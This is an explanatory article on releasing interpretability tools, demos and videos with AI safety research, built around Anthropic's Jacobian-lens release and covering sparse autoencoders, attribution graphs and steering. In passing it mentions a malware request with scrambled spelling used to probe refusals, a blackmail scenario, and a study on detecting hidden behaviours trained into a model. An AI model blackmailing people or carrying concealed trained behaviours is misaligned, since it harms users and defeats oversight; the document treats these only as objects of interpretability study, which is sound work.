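# Publishing interpretability tools, demos and videos with AI safety research: benefits and risks

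## What is released with an interpretability result, and why

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside an artificial intelligence (AI) model and why the model produces its outputs. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that looks for the model's internal computations. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that much of this work is motivated by the hope that understanding a model's internal workings will help people detect and control dangerous behaviour. They add that it is not yet clear whether current methods are good enough for that.

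Interpretability groups often publish other materials with a paper, such as code, a website where visitors can try the method, an illustrated article for general readers and sometimes a video. These materials affect who can check the result, who hears about it and how they interpret it. Some may also help people misuse a model or build a more powerful one.

### Basic concepts

A *model* here is a neural network, which consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and rules for combining them with an input to produce an output. Developers choose the procedure that adjusts the weights during training, but not what the model learns from it. A language model processes text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a score to every possible next token.

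*Activations* are the numbers a model computes on the way from input to output. They change with the input, while the model's weights stay the same. Language models compute activations in successive stages called *layers*, and each token has its own set at each layer.

A *neuron* is a unit of the network, and its activation is a single number. In the mid-2010s, researchers who inspected individual neurons found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. Many other neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to label.

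Researchers look for *features*, which are directions or patterns in a model's activations that they can link to a concept, such as a particular city or an error in computer code. The link is the researchers' interpretation, since the model contains no labels.

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of features from a large dictionary. It is "sparse" because only a few features are active at once. By mid-2024 researchers were using SAEs on models with billions of parameters.

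An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download, such as Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen. Anyone who has the weights can read and change the model's activations. Users of a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, see only what the company chooses to show.

### The parts of a release

| Part | What it contains | Whom it mainly serves |
|---|---|---|
| Technical paper | The method, the experiments and their limits | Other researchers |
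| Plain-language post | The main findings without the mathematics | Journalists, officials and general readers |
| Code | Software that runs the method | Researchers and programmers who can run a model themselves |
| Trained components | Parts that someone has already computed for a given model, such as an SAE | Researchers who would otherwise have to train their own |
| Hosted demo | A web page that runs the method for visitors | Students, and anyone without the hardware or the programming skill |
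| Video | A short narrated account | People who will not read the post |
| Outside commentary | Assessments by people outside the group | Readers who cannot judge the paper alone |

Few releases have every part, but Anthropic's release of 6 July 2026 on what it calls the J-space does. Its researchers had developed the Jacobian lens (J-lens), a method that lists the words an internal state makes a model more likely to say later. The J-space is the set of internal patterns that the lens reads. The researchers compare it to the "global workspace" described by a theory in neuroscience. In that theory, information becomes consciously accessible once it enters a small shared channel that the rest of the brain can use.

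The technical paper is *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Gurnee and colleagues (2026). Its experiments use Claude Sonnet 4.5 by default. The authors confirmed key results on Claude Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and did some analyses on Opus 4.6. The paper is a web page with a version of the authors' interactive viewer built in. Readers can move the cursor over a grid of token positions and layers to see which word ranks highest in each cell, and pin a word to follow its rank. In one example, the authors asked Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. The words "halfway" and "done" rank high in the grid, although neither appears in the prompt or the answer. The viewer covers a handful of prompts that the authors chose, and they warn readers who apply the lens to new text to expect some readouts that make no sense.

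Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a separate post for general readers, retells the main experiments with pictures and no equations. In one experiment, the researchers asked the model how many legs the animal that spins webs has. When they replaced its internal pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", its answer changed from 8 to 6. The post also directs readers to the paper, the code, the demo and the commentaries.

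The code is a repository named *jacobian-lens*. It computes a lens for an open-weight model, applies it and draws the same kind of grid as the paper. Anthropic released it under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone reuse and alter it. The package includes a worked notebook and sets of test prompts, but no model weights. Its notes describe it as a "reference implementation" that Anthropic does not maintain or accept contributions to, so researchers who build on it should expect to maintain it themselves. Computing a lens takes fairly little computation. The paper uses 1,000 text sequences of 128 tokens for each lens, and according to the notes the usable minimum is about 100.

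Anthropic worked with Neuronpedia, Decode Research's free website for interpretability tools, to host the demo. Four days after the launch, Neuronpedia announced that it had added ten more models from the Gemma, Llama, GPT-OSS and Qwen families. It also offered ready-made lenses for 36 models, the largest a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, and invited users to contribute more. These lenses are the trained components of the release, and the *jacobian lens* download page lists them under the MIT licence, which is also permissive.

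The paper's main claims are about Claude, whose weights Anthropic does not publish. The tools that outsiders can run all work on open-weight models. A visitor to the demo can watch the method work on Qwen or Gemma, but cannot repeat the experiments on the Claude models in the paper.

Anthropic also released a video with an accompanying post on X, and Axios quoted both in *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* (2026). In the video, Anthropic describes telling Claude to think about the Golden Gate Bridge while copying an unrelated sentence. "Bridge" and "California" then appeared among the words in the J-space. The equivalent experiment in the paper and the written post uses citrus fruits, so a reader who looks there for the video's example will find only a similar one.

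The last part was a set of three invited commentaries, which Anthropic published together as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). The commentators include two neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory, four researchers who study whether AI systems could be conscious, and Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind. Nanda's commentary, which includes a replication on an open-weight model, also appeared on the forum LessWrong as *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, with a note that Anthropic had asked for a public review.

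The commentaries partly served as peer review. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache exchanged several rounds of questions with Jack Lindsey of Anthropic in May and June 2026, and they report that the paper changed partly in response. For example, they had objected that the J-space seemed to hold about 25 concepts at once, far more than human working memory. Later analyses suggested that many of these were facets of the same thing, and that there were closer to six coherent ideas. However, Anthropic chose the reviewers, and two of them were assessing a result that, if it holds, supports their own theory.

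### How releases came to take this form

Much of this practice goes back to *Distill*, an online machine learning journal launched on 20 March 2017. In his launch post, *Distill* (2017), Michael Nielsen complained that most academic journals were "stuck in the early 1900s". He wanted articles to combine explanation, code, data and interactive graphics so that readers could work directly with a model. The journal published a series of studies visualising what neural networks had learned, which led to a research programme called Circuits. Barez and colleagues credit this early work with laying the foundation of modern mechanistic interpretability. In 2020 OpenAI applied the same idea on a larger scale with Microscope, a website of images showing what the neurons in several well-known vision models respond to.

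*Distill* stopped accepting submissions in July 2021. Its editors (Distill, 2021) gave several reasons, and the main practical one was labour. They had founded the journal on the theory that researchers would make more interactive articles if a real journal published them and they received academic credit, but after four years they no longer believed this. They had found that institutions open to unusual formats took good work seriously wherever it appeared, while conservative ones did not change their minds. They thought authors were held back by the effort involved and the need for a rare combination of scientific and design skill.

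Distill's editors warned in their guide for authors that an outstanding article often took more than 100 hours to write and illustrate. These volunteer editors spent more than 50 hours on the diagrams and prose of some early articles, which they compared to writing a short article themselves. They also mentored authors whose work they might later have to reject, and several editors burned out. The hours are estimates rather than logged time, but the editors had done the work many times.

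The editors expected most authors to publish such articles on their own websites, and they left the journal's template free to use. Anthropic's interpretability researchers have published similar articles on their own site, the Transformer Circuits Thread, since late 2021, including the J-space paper.

More recent releases have added reusable parts:

- In 2024 Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a large collection of SAEs and related components for its open-weight Gemma 2 models.
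- On 31 March 2025 Neuronpedia made its own software open source and, according to Neuronpedia's newsletter, *The Residual Stream*, published 4 terabytes of data with it.
- On 29 May 2025 Anthropic released circuit-tracer, a code library that produces attribution graphs, which are diagrams estimating which features influenced which others on one prompt.
- In January 2026 the newsletter announced Gemma Scope 2, the successor to Google DeepMind's collection.
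- In May 2026 it announced a collaboration with Anthropic on natural language autoencoders, which turn an activation into a written description and then try to reconstruct the activation from that text.

The circuit-tracer release shows how these parts fit together. According to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), two participants in the company's fellowship programme wrote the library, and Decode Research connected it to Neuronpedia. The graphs for Gemma depended on transcoders from Gemma Scope. (A transcoder resembles an SAE but is trained to imitate what one part of a model computes.) The first examples used two small models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. Two weeks later, Lin's *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (2025) reported that users had made almost 5,000 graphs. It also pointed readers to a long video explainer on the YouTube channel Latent Space.

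This division of labour has probably reduced the work needed for each new release. A *Distill* article needed its own hand-made diagrams, whereas Neuronpedia could add ten models to the J-lens demo in a few days because the website already existed. People still write and illustrate good explanations largely by hand.

### Why groups release more than a paper

The best-known argument for taking this trouble is *Research Debt* (2017), by Chris Olah and Shan Carter. Both were editors of *Distill*, which published the essay two days after launching. Research debt is the effort that researchers leave to their readers when they do not explain or digest an idea properly. Olah and Carter start from a trade-off between the author's effort to explain an idea and the readers' effort to understand it.

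An author explains an idea once, but every reader has to work to understand it. The essay puts the total effort at roughly *a* + *bN*, where *a* is the effort of explaining, *b* is the effort of understanding and *N* is the number of people involved. More work on the explanation raises *a* and lowers *b*. Because *N* multiplies only *b*, the extra work saves more effort as the audience grows. Olah's average blog post had over 100,000 readers, so saving each of them one second would save about 30 hours.

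The same calculation applies to *Distill*, whose guide claimed tens of thousands of readers per article. With 10,000 readers, 100 hours of work breaks even if the article saves each reader 36 seconds. But this assumes that every reader would otherwise have worked through the idea, when many would have left instead. It also assumes that the explanation is right, since a clear account of a mistaken result spreads the mistake to the same 10,000 people.

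The person who does the work is also not the one whose effort it saves. Olah and Carter thought this was the main obstacle. In their view, good researchers did not find it worthwhile to divert energy from getting results, and those who did want to explain research had no career path. They also acknowledged less admirable motives for not explaining it, such as wanting one's work to look difficult or to keep competitors from catching up, but considered them minor.

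In their announcements, groups mostly say they release these materials so that other researchers can use and build on them. Anthropic said it was releasing circuit-tracer "so that anyone can build on our research", and hoped that others would both apply the tools and improve them. It linked the release to safety by citing its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had argued that understanding of AI systems lags far behind progress in their capabilities. If he is right, more people need to be able to do this research, and most of them work outside the companies that own the largest models. In its newsletter, Neuronpedia makes a broader case for access, offering "interpretability tools for absolutely everyone, for free".

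Another stated reason is that some things are easier to understand by trying them. Gurnee and colleagues encourage readers to explore the viewer to build an intuition for what the lens shows. Barez and colleagues published notebooks with worked examples alongside their survey for the same purpose.

Another reason is to encourage public discussion. In the J-space post, Anthropic says that decisions about building systems with experiences like those of humans and animals would need input from philosophers, scientists, religious leaders, governments and the public, and that it hopes the work will lead to a broader discussion. A technical paper alone would not reach most of those people.

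Groups say less about what they gain themselves, and reputation is the best documented of these motives. *Distill*'s guide listed scholarly recognition and a large readership among the reasons to publish there, and it warned that outside contributors might get less credit for work on someone's personal website. The editors later acknowledged that critics saw the journal as a way to promote its own editors, and that they had held back several of their own articles because of this criticism. They defended such articles as a public good that took immense effort, though the same article may well serve the public and promote its editors.

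There is little evidence on recruitment. Neuronpedia's August 2025 newsletter advertised a fellowship alongside new features for attribution graphs, so news about a tool can at least be used to advertise jobs. Neither of Anthropic's two announcements gives influencing policy as an aim, though in the J-space post Anthropic names governments among those whose input it wants.

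## How the tools turn a model's internal numbers into a display

The demos and viewers in these releases all start from activations. Each token's activations include the *residual stream*, a list of usually several thousand numbers to which every layer adds its results. After the last layer, the model rescales this list (normalisation) and multiplies it by a fixed table of numbers, the *unembedding matrix*. This gives one score, or *logit*, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the scores to probabilities.

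People can't make sense of several thousand raw numbers by reading them, so each tool replaces them with something shorter, such as a label, a diagram or a list of words. This always leaves out some information, and which information depends on the tool.

### Feature dashboards

A feature dashboard is a page about one feature. It usually shows a label, some texts in which the feature is active, and the tokens the feature makes the model more or less likely to produce.

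To make one, researchers first train an SAE. They run the model over a large amount of text and record its activations at one place in the network. The SAE's encoder turns each activation, *x*, into a much longer list of feature strengths, *f*, most of which are zero. Its decoder turns *f* back into an approximation of the original, *x̂*. It does this by taking one fixed direction per feature, multiplying each by its strength and adding up the results. In the standard version, training makes the following total as small as possible:

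*L* = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ* Σ |*fᵢ*|

The first term is the reconstruction error, which measures how far the approximation is from the original. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the active features. The researchers choose *λ*, the weight of the penalty. Suppose switching on one more feature would reduce the first term by 0.3 but add 0.5 to the second. The total would rise by 0.2, so training discourages the SAE from using that feature, and the approximation omits the detail the feature would have captured. A smaller *λ* would keep the detail, but people would have more active features to read.

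In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of two-part total to train a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can each contribute to several later layers. Their penalty levels off as a feature gets stronger, so strengthening an already very active feature adds little to the total penalty. Their largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model used an average of 88 active features per token and had a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, the error was 21.7% even with 235 features per token.

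Next, the researchers run the model and the trained dictionary over public collections of documents and chatbot conversations, and record where each feature is active. Each feature's page in *Circuit Tracing* shows the passages that activate it most, along with weaker examples down towards zero, and highlights the tokens on which it is active. The weaker examples are useful because a feature can look more specific than it is when a reader sees only the strongest ones. The page also lists the output tokens that the feature directly promotes or suppresses, which are usually more informative for features in later layers.

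The next step is to label the feature. In an automatic system, a language model receives the example texts and writes a short description. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from automatic labels but generally found human labels more reliable.

Human labels can also be wrong. The researchers could check their labels for addition features by running all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and charting when each feature was active. They found they had made many mistakes when labelling the same features from example texts. For example, they had labelled one feature "the sum ends in 5", but it actually responded to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. Those sums do end in 5, so the example texts fitted the wrong label. Most concepts have no complete list of cases to check, and the researchers expected features related to refusing requests to be much harder to label correctly.

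A correct label can still suggest that a feature covers more than it does. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them. They found none, because the dictionary had split the concept into several narrower features. A visitor who opens one page about "during" therefore sees only part of what the model uses to produce that word. A general feature can also have gaps, such as one for US cities that is inactive for New York and Los Angeles because more specific features cover them. Some features also mix unrelated things. One that the researchers grouped under "Michael Jordan" was more active on the word "synergy".

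Other problems come from training SAEs. Barez and colleagues list features that never activate, duplicate features, and dictionaries that differ when researchers repeat the training from another random starting point. A dashboard for one feature shows none of these problems, because a visitor would have to compare the feature with the rest of the dictionary, or with a second dictionary, to see them.

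### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph estimates how features influence each other on a single prompt. Making one starts with building a more readable copy of the model. Each layer of a language model contains attention, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes the information at each token. Ameisen and colleagues kept the attention and replaced the MLPs with their transcoder to make what they call a *replacement model*. With the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, the replacement model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original model completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, so it left out the easiest cases.

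A copy that disagrees with the original this often is a poor guide to it, so the researchers correct the copy for each prompt they study. They add *error nodes*, which supply whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct, and hold the attention patterns and normalisation at the values the original model computed. These corrections guarantee that the copy gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, so the match is not evidence that the two reach the output in the same way.

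The software then estimates the influences between nodes in a graph, which represent the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the errors and the likely output tokens. The strength of the arrow from one feature to another is the first feature's activation multiplied by the weight connecting them. With attention and normalisation fixed, the strengths of the arrows into a feature add up to the input that determines whether it becomes active. The *circuit-tracer* library does this calculation for open-weight models that already have trained transcoders.

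Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the software prunes the graph, keeping the nodes and arrows that most influence the output. With the default settings in *Circuit Tracing*, this typically removes about nine nodes in ten and leaves a graph that explains 20% less of the model's behaviour. The researchers tried several settings on one prompt about an acronym. The default kept 55 nodes and scored 0.70 for completeness, an estimate of how much of the input to the important nodes the graph accounts for. A setting that pruned less scored 0.87 but kept 236 nodes, which is a lot for a person to read.

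The researchers then label the remaining features and group similar ones. In another acronym example, the model completed the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three of the active features responded to the word "digital" in different contexts or with different capitalization. For this prompt, it only mattered that the word starts with D, so the researchers put all three in one box. They tried automatic grouping, but no method gave them every grouping they needed.

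The simplified diagram that most readers see depends heavily on the researchers' judgement. The researchers did not measure how much of the model's behaviour these diagrams explain, because the diagrams often leave out necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features for "this is a math problem" on an addition prompt.

#### Testing a graph

An attribution graph is a hypothesis about the original model, and researchers test it by changing features and observing the effect. Neuronpedia added controls for this to its hosted graphs in August 2025. Lin (2025), in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, demonstrated them with the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". The correct answer is Austin, and the graph suggested that the model reaches it through "Texas" and "capital". When Lin suppressed the "capital" group of features, the model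 answered "Texas". When he suppressed the "Texas" group, it answered "Albany", the capital of New York. Adding a feature for California changed the answer to "Sacramento". Lin considered the two suppression results strong evidence for the hypothesis, but not proof.

Some test results are harder to explain. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku appears to work out the last digit and the approximate size of the sum separately. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as expected if it had added 9 and 9 for the last digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The graph identified the right part of the calculation but didn't fully explain it.

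The researchers also describe their tests as coarse. They usually changed whole groups of features at once and checked only whether the effects went in the expected direction. They also tried the change over different ranges of layers and used the range with the largest effect, which makes a positive result easier to get.

#### How much the graphs leave unexplained

There is no single figure for how much of a model's output a graph explains, but *Circuit Tracing* contains several partial ones. In one example graph, about 61% of the influence on the output came from the prompt's tokens through readable features. The other 39% or so started at error nodes, which nobody can interpret. These figures are for one prompt in the 18-layer model, not an average for the method.

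The researchers also made the same changes in the corrected copy and in the original model, and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects were similar, at about 0.8 on a scale where 1 means they point in the same direction and 0 means they are unrelated. The differences grew over the following layers. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the model. The graphs are therefore a reasonable guide to which features influence each other, but they are less reliable for long chains of effects.

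The method fails on some prompts because the important step happens in the attention, which the graph holds fixed. The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku when the Second World War ended and offered 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The graph showed that the model answered "B" because a feature for text following "(b)" was active on the correct option, but it did not show how the model had recognised 1945 as correct.

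In another test, a request for malware had scrambled spelling, and the model refused it. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had led to the refusal. This is a significant gap for safety work, where unusual prompts are often of most interest.

By default, the graphs also omit inactive features. For example, the researchers had found "can't answer" features that other features suppress when the model recognises a name. Explaining why a model invented an answer requires knowing why those features were off, but the graph leaves them out unless someone already suspects that they matter.

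Anthropic acknowledged part of this when it released the tools, writing that the graphs "partially" reveal the steps behind an output. Hosted versions can have further limits. When Neuronpedia added graphs for the model Qwen3-4B, it limited prompts to 64 tokens and did not yet offer the controls for changing features, so visitors could not test a graph there.

### The Jacobian lens

The J-lens needs no trained dictionary and no labels, because its output consists of tokens from the model's own vocabulary.

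Let *h* be the residual stream at a chosen layer and *z* the residual stream at the final layer. A small change to one number in *h* changes the numbers in *z*, both at the same token and at later ones. The Jacobian is the table of the rates at which each number in *z* changes with each number in *h*. For example, if raising the third number in *h* by 0.01 raises the fifth number in *z* by 0.02, the entry for that pair is 2.

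On a single text, the Jacobian reflects both the model's general tendency to put a concept into words and the particular use it is making of the concept there. Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, wanted only the general tendency, so they averaged over many texts and positions:

*J* = average of ∂*z*(*t′*) / ∂*h*(*t*), over texts and over positions *t* and *t′*, with *t′* ≥ *t*

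Here *t* is the position of the token whose state changes, and *t′* is the position where the effect appears. The result is one matrix for each layer. The default lens for Claude Sonnet 4.5 stops one layer before the last, because including the last layer sometimes added noise.

To read a particular state, the software multiplies it by *J* and then applies the model's own final steps:

lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* · norm(*J h*))

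In this formula, norm is the final normalisation and *W* is the unembedding matrix. It gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and the viewer's grid shows the highest-scoring token.

An older method, the *logit lens*, leaves out *J*. An identity matrix is one that leaves any list of numbers unchanged, so putting it in place of *J* turns *J h* into *h*. The formula then becomes:

softmax(*W* · norm(*h*))

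The logit lens treats an intermediate state as if it were in the final layer's format. This works fairly well near the end of the model, but it often gives meaningless word fragments in earlier layers, where the format is different. The J-lens uses *J* to correct for the difference.

*J-Space* (2026), an article on the Hugging Face community site, compares the logit lens and the J-lens on a 34-layer Gemma model with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". With the logit lens, "spider" and "legs" appeared only after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29. With the J-lens, "spiders" appeared at layer 21 and ranked first from layer 22 to layer 24, before "legs" and "claws" replaced it. This is only one prompt, but it shows why a visitor might see an intermediate step with one lens and miss it with the other.

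Gurnee and colleagues also compared the J-lens with the *tuned lens*, which researchers train to predict the model's final output from each layer. The tuned lens tended to skip intermediate steps. On a prompt where the model had to arrive at "Mars" before answering "red", the tuned lens showed "red" from early on. Of the three lenses, the J-lens was the best at finding known intermediate steps, but the worst at predicting the next token through most of the model. Gurnee and colleagues regard the poor predictions as a benefit because the lens is meant to show how the model reaches an answer.

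#### What the word list leaves out

*J* describes what the later layers do with a state on average over many texts, but those layers may do something different with it on the prompt the visitor is viewing.

The lens can also name only concepts that have a single token. A phrase such as "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. In a scenario involving blackmail, the lens showed "black", which the reader had to recognise as the start of "blackmail". The researchers built an extension that can show the whole word, but someone has to choose its vocabulary in advance, and it sometimes skips ahead to the answer, as the tuned lens does.

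The list also does not show how the concepts relate. If "spider", "legs" and "eight" all appear, a reader will naturally combine them into a sentence, but the list would be the same even if the model had connected them differently.

The lens also covers only part of the model. In roughly the first third of the model, the words are mostly noise, and the researchers do not know whether those layers hold nothing the model could put into words or whether the lens fails to read it. In the layers where the lens does work, the J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variance in the activations, or how much they vary from case to case. Most of the activity is therefore in patterns that the list does not capture. *J-Space* notes that variance is not a direct measure of information, so the 10% figure does not measure how much of the model's information the lens shows.

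A grid of words can hide all this because some token always ranks first, so every cell shows a word even where the model's internal state has little to do with any word.

An SAE can find some features that the J-lens misses, such as those with no short name and those unrelated to what the model might say. But it takes more work, because researchers have to train the dictionary and then interpret it.

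### Steering and swaps

The displays above let a visitor read a model's internal state. Steering controls let the visitor change it. The simplest kind adds a direction to the residual stream:

*h* → *h* + *αv*

Here *v* is the direction for a concept, and *α* is the strength, which the visitor often sets with a slider or a number box. A negative *α* suppresses the concept. The direction can come from an SAE feature or from the J-lens, which provides one for each token in the vocabulary. Researchers can also remove the concept completely by subtracting the part of *h* that lies along *v*, which is called *ablation*. The visitor then compares the model's output with and without the change.

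A swap exchanges two concepts. It is a more precise test than steering, because it predicts a particular new answer.

#### Worked example: the spider prompt

In the spider experiment, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and its top answer was "8". Neither the prompt nor the answer contains the word "spider", but a person would have to think of a spider and then recall how many legs it has. The researchers wanted to know whether the model does something similar.

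They first applied the J-lens, which listed "spider" in the intermediate layers.

Next they took the lens directions for "spider" and "ant" and calculated how much of each was present in the model's state. The two directions can overlap, so the calculation has to avoid counting the shared part twice. Suppose the amounts were 5 for "spider" and 1 for "ant" (these numbers are made up for illustration). Exchanging them means reducing "spider" by 4 and increasing "ant" by 4:

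new *h* = *h* − 4*v*(spider) + 4*v*(ant)

The paper gives the general formula as:

new *h* = *h* + *V*(*σ*(*c*) − *c*)

*V* contains the two directions, *c* contains the two amounts, and *σ* swaps the amounts. The part of the state outside the two directions does not change.

The researchers made this change at every token position and let the model continue. Its top answer changed from "8" to "6", the number of legs on an ant.

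#### What the swap proves that the word list does not

The word list shows that the model's state contained a pattern associated with "spider", but not that the model used the pattern to reach its answer. In its post for general readers, Anthropic compares a pattern the model doesn't use to a scoreboard, which follows a game without affecting it. If the "spider" pattern had only recorded a calculation happening elsewhere, changing it would have left the answer at 8.

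The model's new answer was 6, the number of legs on an ant, so the later layers evidently used the pattern to identify the animal. Almost any damage to a model might stop it from answering 8, but damage alone is unlikely to produce 6.

Another possible explanation is that the direction for "spider" contains some of the pattern for "8", and the direction for "ant" some of the pattern for "6". The swap would then have inserted the new answer directly, without the model needing to look anything up. To check this, Gurnee and colleagues compared swaps of the intermediate concept with swaps of the answer itself, over a range of layers. If the concept swap worked only by inserting the answer, both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth. The concept swap typically took effect about 17% earlier, which supports the idea that the model identifies the animal before it works out the number.

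Another experiment shows more directly why a word list is not enough. The researchers gave the model different tasks based on Spanish passages, and "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens about equally often in every task. They then swapped "Spanish" for "French". When asked to name the language, the model now said French, and when asked for a famous author who wrote in it, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when it had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The results were similar across eight passages. Someone looking only at the word lists could not have told which tasks depended on "Spanish".

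#### How often swaps work

The swap worked on the spider prompt, but swaps often fail. The researchers tried swaps on 50 factual prompts that each had one unstated intermediate step. The swap produced the expected new answer on 54% of the prompts in Claude Haiku 4.5 and on 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

They also tested whether the same swap works for different questions. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent to the correct ones for China. Across a wider set of countries, months, animals and number words, the swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101.

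Swaps failed most often when the original concept appeared only weakly in the lens, as with number words. The model may handle small numbers in some other way, or the lens may have the wrong direction for them. The model may therefore have been using a concept even if swapping it fails.

The researchers also checked whether the J-space matters more than the rest of the model's state. For 90 prompts, they found the pattern for the intermediate concept without using the J-lens, then split it into parts inside and outside the J-space. Swapping the inside part changed the answer as expected on 61% of prompts. Swapping the outside part, which was much larger, did so on 28%, but on only 6% when they kept the J-space from changing. This is good evidence that the words the lens shows correspond to something the model uses in this kind of reasoning.

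Even a successful swap does not show which components turned "spider" into "8", or whether the model would use the same steps on a different prompt. The prompts that a group chooses to show in a hosted demo are usually ones where the method worked, so a visitor should try more than one example before drawing a conclusion.

### The four displays compared

The tests in the last column need access to the model's activations, so outsiders can run them only on open-weight models.

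| Display | What it shows | What it leaves out | What would test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature dashboard | One feature's label, example texts that activate it, and the tokens it promotes or suppresses | What the SAE failed to reconstruct; uses of the feature that the example texts miss; whether the model relies on it | Use the label to predict where the feature will be active in new texts, then steer with it and check the effect |
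| Attribution graph | Estimated influences between active features on one prompt | Error nodes' contents; how attention chose where to look; inactive features; anything the pruning removed | Change a feature in the original model and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts |
| J-lens word grid | The tokens that a state makes the model more likely to say, on average, at each position and layer | Concepts without a single token; relations between concepts; most of the variance in the activations | Swap a listed concept for another and check for the specific answer that should follow |
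| Steering or swap control | How the output changes after an edit to the model's internal state | The steps between the edit and the new output; other routes to the same answer; whether the effect holds on other prompts | Repeat the edit on many prompts, try unrelated directions at the same strength, and compare with a direct swap of the answer |

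## What other researchers gain: checking, reuse and correction

Anyone who wants to test one of these displays needs working code, the trained components and a model to run them on. Without a release, a second group has to rebuild the code and components from the paper's description. If its results differ from the paper's, it may not be able to tell whether the cause is the model or a mistake in its own code. When the J-lens was released, outsiders began testing it straight away, and they have published failures as well as successes.

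### What a second study costs

Researchers call computing a lens for a particular model "fitting" it. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), a paper on detecting hidden behaviours that someone has trained into a model, sets out the cost. Each text takes one forward pass, which is an ordinary run of the model, and *d* backward passes, where *d* is the number of values in the residual stream. Each backward pass calculates how one value in the final state depends on the earlier ones. For *n* texts:

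backward passes = *n* × *d*

With *d* = 4,096, the 1,000 texts that Anthropic used would take about 4.1 million backward passes, while 10 texts would take about 41,000. The software runs many of these passes at once.

Ten texts may be enough to fit a lens. In *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, Neel Nanda points to tests in the original paper in which a lens fitted on 10 texts of 128 tokens was almost as good as the full version. Even one text gave a respectable result, although Anthropic recommends about 100 in the notes to its code.

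People can fit a lens for a small model at home. *jspace-lenses* (2026), a set of files on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, reports doing so overnight on a laptop, and *The Jacobian lens* (2026), a chapter of an online tutorial, reports a fit that took about 11 hours. Nanda's group fitted a lens for a much larger model on a server with eight Nvidia H200 chips, but did not check the lens very thoroughly.

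| Source | Model | Texts | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *jspace-lenses* | DeepSeek-Coder, 1.3 billion parameters | 40 | Apple M4 laptop | Overnight, at about 9 minutes per text |
| *The Jacobian lens* | Qwen3.5, 0.8 billion parameters | 100 | Laptop | About 11 hours |
| *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* | Qwen3.5, 397 billion parameters | 4 | Eight H200 chips | About 1 hour |

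A lens needs to be fitted only once for each model, so one person's overnight run can serve everyone who downloads the file. *U-Space* (2026), a study of uncertainty in language models, had to fit a lens for the model Magistral 1.1 because nobody had published one. It used Anthropic's code and 100 texts. Sharing SAEs saves even more, because they take far more computation to train. *J-Space* reports that the Gemma Scope researchers named the cost of training a full set as a barrier outside large laboratories.

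A release also saves programming time. *JLence* (2026), a public code repository, rebuilt the method from another writer's description of it. The code came to a few hundred lines and needed four tests to make sure it was right. One test compared the computed Jacobian with the effect of actually nudging the model's state. On the largest model the two differed by 7% because of rounding error in the test, not a fault in the lens. Making the nudge ten times bigger reduced the difference to about 0.5%. Someone using tested code would not have had to investigate this discrepancy.

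Published code may soon save other researchers more work in checking their own implementation than in writing it. Nanda reports that an AI coding agent given only the paper reproduced the method fairly well, but he still recommends checking the result carefully. That is easier with a version known to be correct for comparison.

### Finding mistakes with a published lens

A lens with a mistake in it still produces words, and they often look sensible. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* describes fitting lenses for 24 saved versions of one model, from early training to the finished product. Four attempts were wrong, although none of them looked wrong.

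The mistakes were in details that a reader of the main formula could easily miss:

- A layer's state means the numbers leaving the layer, not the numbers entering it.
- The lens should aim at the second-to-last layer, not the last.
- The calculation should leave out the first few tokens and the final token of each text.
- The averaging should be done within each text first and then across texts, so that long texts do not count for more.

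The author found these errors only by running the code on a different model, Qwen3.5-4B, for which someone had already published a lens. With the first mistake, the author's lens and the published one had a cosine similarity of 0.96, where 1 means they point in exactly the same direction. The author notes that a difference this small could pass for random noise. After the corrections, the similarity was 0.9984.

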